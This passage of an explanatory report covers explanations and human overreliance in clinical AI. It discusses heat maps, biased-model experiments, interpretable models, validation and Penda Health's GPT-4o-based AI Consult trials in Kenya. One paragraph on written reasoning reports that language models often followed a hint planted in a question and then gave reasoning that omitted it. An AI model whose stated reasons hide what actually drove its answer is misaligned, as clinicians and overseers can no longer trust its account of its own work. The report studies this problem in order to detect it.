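Developers can test faithfulness by blanking out the highlighted parts, as the ToxLens team did with fragments of molecules. But a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. Suppose a model has learned to predict pneumonia for anyone whose X-ray suggests an age of 80 or more. It predicts pneumonia for two 84-year-olds, one of whom actually has heart failure:

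| Heat map | Patient with pneumonia | Patient with heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: marks the thin bones that indicate age | Right answer, suspicious explanation | Wrong answer, suspicious explanation |
| Unfaithful: marks a shadow on the lung | Right answer, convincing explanation | Wrong answer, convincing explanation |

The heat map looks the same in both columns, so the doctor can't use it to determine which column the patient is in. If the doctor rejected every prediction with a suspicious heat map, they would reject a correct one too and have to diagnose both patients without the model's help.

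A model can also be wrong for a reason that looks sensible. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. A model classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise, so the user has to read the whole review to see that the answer is wrong. The same kind of explanation is enough when a model is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, because the user can check the answer from those words alone.

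The main factors behind a prediction from medical records may not show whether it is right either. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*, a guide to assessing explanations, warns that the same inputs may contribute most to both correct and incorrect predictions.

### When a drawn path helps

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the maze example in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved alone in pilot studies. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, which is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept:

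| Explanation | Maze | Overreliance, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path | 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path | 50 × 50 | Lower |
| Written directions, such as "left, up, right" | All three sizes | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path that turns blue after crossing a wall | 50 × 50 | Lower, at 0% |

Differences in effort could explain these results. In a small maze, people can find the exit about as easily as they can check a path. In a large one, following a highlighted line saves a lot of work, but matching a long list of directions to the maze doesn't.

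The 0 per cent comes from only 15 people. Even if 18 per cent of all users would accept at least one such error, a group of 15 would have about a one in 20 chance of including no such users.

Pay also affected overreliance. In most of the studies, participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes' work, however many mazes they got right, so accepting an answer that was usually correct was a reasonable way to save effort. When Vasconcelos and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer, overreliance was lower at 50 cents than at one cent. A nurse with four minutes for each patient has a similar reason to skip a check, even if she knows the system makes mistakes.

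The experiment's design favoured explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault in its explanation. A real model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no visible fault, as with the highlighted praise in the film review.

### Highlighted words compared with a confidence score

Many earlier studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so using it without people would have been more accurate. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI raises their accuracy, whether or not they understand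 the explanation.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In one task, about 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. They earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus for accuracy above 90 per cent. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the reviews, so nobody could earn the bonus by always agreeing with it. People working alone scored 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 per cent, better than either people or the AI alone. When the researchers also highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, people scored 88 per cent.

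The small difference between 89 and 88 could easily be due to chance, but it combines two opposite effects. Highlights for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern for logic questions from a law school entrance test, where the explanations were short written arguments. For book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so they could probably tell that it was wrong.

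The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, they tested a second version in which a person chose the phrases to highlight. Showing both sides made people less likely to agree with doubtful advice, but neither version significantly improved overall accuracy. A developer who relied on a satisfaction survey might have wrongly concluded that the human-chosen highlights improved accuracy, because people liked them. For beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw them found the AI useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

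*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a similar result from an experiment with 121 people. Participants found only 10 per cent of infections with a standard clinical rule. With AI advice, three groups found 60 to 62 per cent on average. One group saw the model's performance figures, another saw how much each feature contributed, and the third saw examples. The two groups given explanations did about as well as the group given performance figures.

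### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments with medical staff. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause. According to the medical news site MDedge, accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

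Participants assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). They then saw a model's predictions for six more patients. The predictions came from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps as well and 231 to see none.

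Malcom and Smith describe one such bias in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, where the model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density, so a careful reader had a clue that something was wrong.

| Model | Heat map | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
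|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard | Yes | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | No | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased | Yes | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that participants also chose the correct treatment less often with the biased model (55.1 per cent of the time, with or without explanations) than without AI (70.3 per cent).

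Jabbour and colleagues estimate that the heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have slightly worsened the loss or recovered more than half of it. This result gives a hospital no good reason to rely on heat maps as a safeguard, though it doesn't prove they are useless. The experiment also provides no evidence that heat maps made clinicians trust the biased model more, as highlights did in the beer review experiment.

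In practice, a model may be biased for some patients and accurate for others. These estimates imply that clinicians who saw no heat maps would do worse with the model than without it if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20). With heat maps, the threshold would be about a third, but the intervals are too wide to show that the heat maps raised it.

Detecting the bias would also have had limited benefit. A doctor who realised that the model was relying on bones could ignore its prediction, but would then have to diagnose the patient without help from the model or the heat map, with an expected accuracy of about 73 per cent.

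The participants answered a survey, so they couldn't examine the patient or order another test. Doctors on a ward might catch more errors because they have more information, or fewer because they have less time.

### Answering before seeing the model's advice

If people accept advice without thinking, one remedy is to make them think first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

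Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to give an answer of their own, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions:

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
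| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time, compared with almost half the time for people without AI. The forcing steps recovered a little under half of this loss. That result combines all three steps, and the researchers found no significant differences between them, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

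Forcing people to think hardly changed their accuracy across all meals. If the AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, the figures in the table imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. People caught more bad advice but also rejected more good advice. This could be worthwhile where following a wrong recommendation, such as a dangerous dose, does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

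Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. So a hospital that asks staff to record their own assessment first should expect some complaints and shouldn't take them as evidence that the step has failed.

### Interpretable models

Researchers disagree about what developers should do instead of adding explanations to opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* defines these as models whose calculation people can understand directly, such as a linear regression or a simple decision tree. The calculation is the explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent how the model made its prediction. With an opaque model, the user has to decide whether to trust both the prediction and a separate approximation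 of how the model produced it.

A well-known model of pneumonia deaths shows the advantage of being able to read a model. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* recounts how the model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. They did in the training data, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor using the model to decide whom to send home might have discharged the patients who most needed treatment. If the model is readable, someone with medical knowledge can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and the developer can correct this before release.

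The experiments give less support to the idea that interpretable models help users with individual cases. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people made no better decisions with interpretable models than with explanations added afterwards. Their theory predicts this, because a readable formula shows how the model reached its answer but not whether the answer is right.

The first Epic sepsis model was a logistic regression, a readable type of model, and it still missed two-thirds of the cases in Michigan. But anyone who could inspect its inputs would have seen that it used antibiotic orders. The strongest case for interpretable models is therefore that they let developers and outside reviewers find faults that affect many patients.

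### Validation instead of explanation

Rozario and Čevora, who work for a consultancy, argue that rigorous validation gives users a better reason to trust a model than an explanation does. They compare models with medicines. Patients take drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work and monitoring continues after approval. A developer can also abuse explanations by trying several methods and publishing the one that makes a biased model look fair. Rozario and Čevora report that some of their clients preferred to use the simplified explanation instead of the more accurate model, but give no figures.

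Jabbour and colleagues' results are good evidence for this position. Without heat maps, clinicians were 14.2 percentage points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased one. Adding heat maps to either model changed accuracy by only about two points. A hospital would therefore gain far more by not using the biased model than by explaining its predictions.

However, validation might reveal a bias like the one in this experiment only if the developer reports results by age. A good overall score can hide poor results for one group, as with DeepFam's hard proteins.

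Explanations can suggest which groups to test. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model predicting deaths in intensive care that relied heavily on whether a priest had visited. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* reproduces heat maps whose brightest areas are outside the lungs. A doctor with one patient can do little with such a clue, but a developer can collect hundreds of similar cases and measure the error rate.

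Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) take a more moderate view in *Beyond Explainability*. They want regulators to make validation a central requirement, partly because it is often cheaper than explaining a complex model. But they say this must not become an excuse for secrecy, and that developers should still provide explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

The comparison with medicines also has a limit. A trial shows that a drug helps on average, and the doctor can then watch how the patient responds and stop the treatment. Validation shows how often a model is right, but not which patients it is wrong about. In the beer review experiment, people with the AI's help did better than either the AI or people alone, so they corrected some of its mistakes. They could see the AI's confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often it was right. A well-calibrated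 confidence score comes from validation and helps with individual cases, but the experiment had no group that saw the AI's answers without the score, so its separate effect is unknown.

### Explanations as evidence that users can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation should provide evidence for the answer, even if the model reached that answer another way. In support, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone.

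This fits the theory almost perfectly, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The maze studies are stronger evidence because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how much effort checking took and registered most of their predictions in advance. None of these studies tested the idea on a diagnosis.

Users can verify few medical answers as completely as they can verify a path through a maze, and no predictions about the future. But developers can let users check some of the facts behind an answer, such as suspected bleeding marked on a retinal photograph, the measured toxicity of similar chemicals, or the age of a medicines list. Users can check these against the photograph, the measurements or the patient's own account.

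Before release, the developer should test such evidence on cases where the model is wrong, since any explanation that persuades people to agree would score well in a test with only correct predictions. The developer can also include false explanations as a control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes making them by shuffling the links between patients' features and those features' contributions to the recommended dose. Experts checked that none of the results matched a plausible clinical situation, and clinicians then used these explanations in ten cases without knowing that they were faulty. If clinicians accept a dose just as readily with a shuffled explanation as with a real one, they aren't using the explanation to check the dose.

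## A language model advising clinicians: stating limits for open-ended questions

Each model in the earlier cases answers one fixed question, such as how much a helicopter weighs or whether a patient will develop sepsis. A large language model, trained on huge collections of text to continue a passage word by word, can respond to almost anything a clinician types. Nobody can list every question in advance, so it is hard to state which ones the developer's evidence covers.

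Researchers have tested one such system, AI Consult, in two large studies in working clinics. Penda Health, which developed it, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's model GPT-4o to check the officer's notes and plans for mistakes.

### When the tool interrupts

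Penda's first version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. When the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. It adds instructions that describe the clinic, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of each level of concern. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

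| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

A clinician can acknowledge a red alert and keep the original plan. The software runs its checks early because a previous design ran them only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back.

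Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. At first, missing details of the patient's history did too, but this caused so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the rule. An alert's colour therefore depends partly on how many interruptions clinicians will tolerate.

### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

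A panel of 108 physicians judged the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. These are the results from March onwards:

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Visits with the tool for each error avoided |
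|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 13.9 |

From these figures, we can estimate that the panel judged about 35 per cent of visits to have a diagnostic error without the tool and 29 per cent with it. For treatment errors, the rates were about 57 per cent without the tool and 50 per cent with it.

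The physicians saw only the records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490). If a clinician explained the follow-up plan aloud but didn't write it down, the panel could count that as an error, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. When two of OpenAI's models rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19 to 22 per cent. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had also assessed the notes during the visit, so clinicians were already writing notes to suit one.

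The physicians often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.23 on whether a diagnosis contained an error and 0.22 on whether a treatment did. This makes the absolute error rates uncertain, but it doesn't favour either group, because the physicians didn't know which group was which.

### What active rollout added

In February, clinicians had the tool and some training but little follow-up. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3 per cent, and the confidence interval included zero. Between 35 and 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them.

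Starting in March, Penda appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians, and showed them how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. That share fell to 20 per cent with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent without it. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent, so clinicians were apparently learning to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Penda attributes much of the improvement to this campaign. But its engineers had revised the instructions and cut the average response time to under three seconds during February, so the study can't show how much the campaign contributed.

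The tool had a cost in time. Visits typically took 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached only about 39 per cent of the patients. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had not (7.9 against 12.3 per cent), perhaps because they had got what they wanted.

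Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three cases the tool failed to warn of a problem, one of them a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Two patients died after visits in which the tool produced red alerts. One was in the comparison group, where nobody could see the alerts. The other was an infant in the AI group, treated in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

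### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) tested more rigorously whether patients do better with AI Consult. The trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as missed diagnoses.

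Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, possibly because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. Officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic and only 90 of the 675 at another. If failures were more common at the first clinic, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

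The adjusted result ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a fall from 2 to 1 per cent, but not a modest benefit. According to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool does seem to have rare benefits. A Penda clinician credits it with helping her to find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026).

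An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 per cent, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent and partly in 57.3 per cent. The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases. The trial gave clinicians no extra incentive to act on alerts, unlike Penda's campaign earlier in 2025, so clinicians' responses to the alerts may have limited the benefit more than the quality of the advice did.

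### Why a permissible operating range is hard to state

A sepsis model has a fixed list of inputs, so a developer can set a minimum age or require a blood count. AI Consult also reads free text, where a decisive fact can be worded in any way or left out. One Penda clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicines down. Limits on numerical inputs would not have identified that record as difficult.

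The model also does several jobs, and evidence about one doesn't carry over to the others. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's last colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings:

| Part of the visit | Errors when green | Errors when yellow | Errors when red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
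| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

The colours separated better from worse diagnoses and treatments but provided almost no information about whether the clinician had ordered the right tests.

Answers can also depend on how a clinician presents the case. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave language models 61 cases, 20 times each, either alone, with an expert's comments, or with misleading ones. The comments steered the models toward both accurate and harmful recommendations. A clinician who writes "probably pneumonia" in the notes may therefore get different advice than a colleague who records only the same patient's symptoms. A developer who tests only neutral descriptions has not measured how the model responds to notes that suggest a diagnosis.

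Finally, the supplier may replace the model. Penda designed AI Consult to work with any language model, so it can easily switch to a better one. But Agweyu and colleagues point out that performance is tied to the version tested. Replacing GPT-4o would be a bigger change than the yearly retraining that an FDA change control plan might allow, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

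### What a developer can limit

The developer can still restrict what the system does and state where the evidence comes from. The Kenyan trial shows what such limits could look like:

| Limit | Example from AI Consult and its trial |
|---|---|
| Task | Check five parts of a visit record, instead of answering any medical question |
| Patients | Evidence from urban primary care, without emergencies, vaccinations or routine antenatal visits |
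| Data sources | The patient's record without the name, and instructions based on Kenyan guidelines |
| Model version | The May 2025 release of GPT-4o, with fixed settings and a numbered version of the instructions |
| Permitted actions | Show a colour, a reason and a suggestion, while the clinician prescribes and refers |

Ordinary software can enforce some of these limits. It can switch the tool off for antenatal visits, block untested models and prevent the model from issuing prescriptions. An instruction to the model, such as "follow Kenyan guidelines", is less reliable because the model might not follow it.

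The developer can also limit the sources behind each answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an assistant for skin diseases. It searches a collection of guidelines, textbook chapters and case reports, and gives the best passages to a language model, which must answer from them and cite them. A second model checks whether the passages contain enough information, and the search can run up to three times. The second model rated the passages sufficient for only 45 per cent of the 4,855 exam questions in the main set.

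CORA's developers tested its accuracy only on those questions. If they made it abstain on the others, it would answer only the kind of question it was tested on, but clinicians would get no answer more than half the time. The developers ran the version for doctors on an openly available model because a clinic can keep such a model on its own computers and decide when to change it.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

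Limits reduce the number of errors, and the clinician has to catch the rest. In a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. They intended trained doctors to be able to identify these errors, according to the trial registration on MedPath.

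*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports an average score of 84.9 per cent for physicians given unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent for those whose advice contained the errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the errors.

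Only half the recommendations were wrong, so if the physicians did equally well on the other three cases, they lost about 28 points on the altered ones. They could also ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent consulted it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

A second preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes a 2026 trial of a possible remedy. All 72 physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark questions, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

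This is promising, but the physicians received all the additions together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The researchers had also inserted the errors by hand, so there was little reason to expect the other models to make the same ones. Errors that a language model makes on its own may be harder to catch this way, since models that learn from similar text can make the same mistakes, as the AI weather models did on record-breaking events.

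### Cited sources

A citation lets the clinician check the model's answer, in line with the verifiability argument. Chanda and colleagues tested how well this works with 46 physicians, who answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. The physicians could change their own answers, and they judged that only 60.6 per cent of the cited sources supported CORA's.

Three physicians rated the sources for 192 of the questions. The published percentages are enough to rebuild the table, counting an answer as supported if most of them found at least one supporting source:

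| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting source | 143 | 11 | 154 |
| No supporting source | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| Total | 168 | 24 | 192 |

Checking the sources would have exposed 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) and would also have cast doubt on 25 correct ones. The check gives a useful warning, but the other 11 wrong answers appeared to have support. A source can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the drug suits the particular patient.

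The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice. The danger was in cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong. In these cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 when they saw no support for CORA's, but only 8 times out of 23 when a source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

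The test also made checking easier than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and required a judgement on every source. A busy clinician may see that a citation exists and not open it.

### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a user can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. It wavers on 40 of these and on 90 of the 900 it gets right. A wavering answer is then wrong 31 per cent of the time (40 of 130), which justifies a closer look. But the other 60 errors come back the same every time, and repetition makes them look more reliable. (These figures are invented.)

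A setting called temperature also affects how much the answers vary. In the Kenyan trial it was 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely words almost every time. At that setting, agreement between repeated answers would be weak evidence that they were right.

A model's answer can also include a confidence level, but that level is generated text like the rest of the answer, so the developer has to test its calibration. Chanda and colleagues cite research that found language models could not identify which of their answers users should distrust.

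AI Consult's colours combine likelihood with severity, so they aren't a pure measure of confidence, but a clinician could reasonably take green to mean that a plan is sound. In the 2025 study, the physicians found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the visits that ended in green for diagnosis, and a treatment error in a third of those that ended in green for treatment. A rough estimate of how many visits had each colour, based on the widths of the published confidence intervals, suggests that more than a quarter of all diagnostic errors came with a green tick and only about a sixth with an unresolved red alert. Some of these "errors" may reflect disagreement among the physicians, but Penda should still tell clinicians that green means only "no problem found".

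### Written reasoning

Feature attributions are hard to read, but a language model can explain its output in ordinary sentences. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) distinguish between explaining how an algorithm reached its decision and explaining why the decision makes sense. They want language models to provide the second kind of explanation to people such as nurses, and acknowledge that developers still have to ensure these explanations are faithful. The paper sets out design principles for such systems but doesn't test whether the explanations help anyone catch an error.

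The reasons a model gives can be true of the patient without being what led to its answer. Suppose a patient's notes include the remark "colleague suspects pneumonia". The model answers "pneumonia" and lists fever, cough and crackling sounds in the lungs as its reasons. If it would have answered "heart failure" without the remark, the list is misleading because it omits the remark, even though every item on it is true. In experiments where researchers put a hint in a question, models often followed the hint and then wrote out reasoning that never mentioned it.

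Nobody can tell from the model's reasoning whether a remark influenced its diagnosis. A developer can test for this by deleting the remark, running the model again and counting how often the diagnosis changes. A clinician can do the same for one patient, but only if they suspect which remark mattered.

Fluent reasons may also make wrong advice more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites evidence that explanations written by language models influence whether clinicians accept a recommendation. The most useful reasons name a fact the clinician can check at once. For example, a clinician can check "No oxygen level recorded" against the record without knowing how the model arrived at it.

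### What benchmark scores establish

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A high score shows that a model can produce the right answer when the question contains the necessary facts. These scores have risen quickly. OpenAI reports that on HealthBench, its own health benchmark, o3 scored twice as high as the earlier GPT-4o.

A language model's score depends on the type of question. In Chanda and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 without search answered 92.7 per cent of multiple-choice questions on skin disease correctly. On open-ended questions from case reports that appeared after its training, it scored 77.1 per cent. A smaller model, Gemma 3, dropped from 76.9 to 37.5 per cent. Some of the older questions may have been in the models' training data, open-ended questions are harder than choosing between given options, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. The comparison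 can't separate these possible causes of the drop. Another language model wrote the open-ended questions and graded the answers.

Even an accurate score on new cases does not measure how well clinicians perform when they use the model. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. However, they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

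Benchmarks also supply the facts that a clinician normally has to find. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* emphasises the skill of diagnosing from unstructured and incomplete information, and advises patients not to use public language models for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care. Penda's safety reports included three cases that AI Consult could not have prevented, because the clinician never entered the necessary detail or the patient left too soon.

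Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but Chanda and colleagues warn that a system's remaining errors can become harder to catch even as its average accuracy improves. They recommend reporting separately what happens when the clinician is right and the system is wrong, which a benchmark score can't show.

A clinic can collect some of the missing evidence before it changes models. As with an updated sepsis alert, Penda could run a new model silently beside the current one, and physicians could review the cases where the two gave different colours. They should also review some visits where both gave green, because comparing the models can't reveal errors that both miss.
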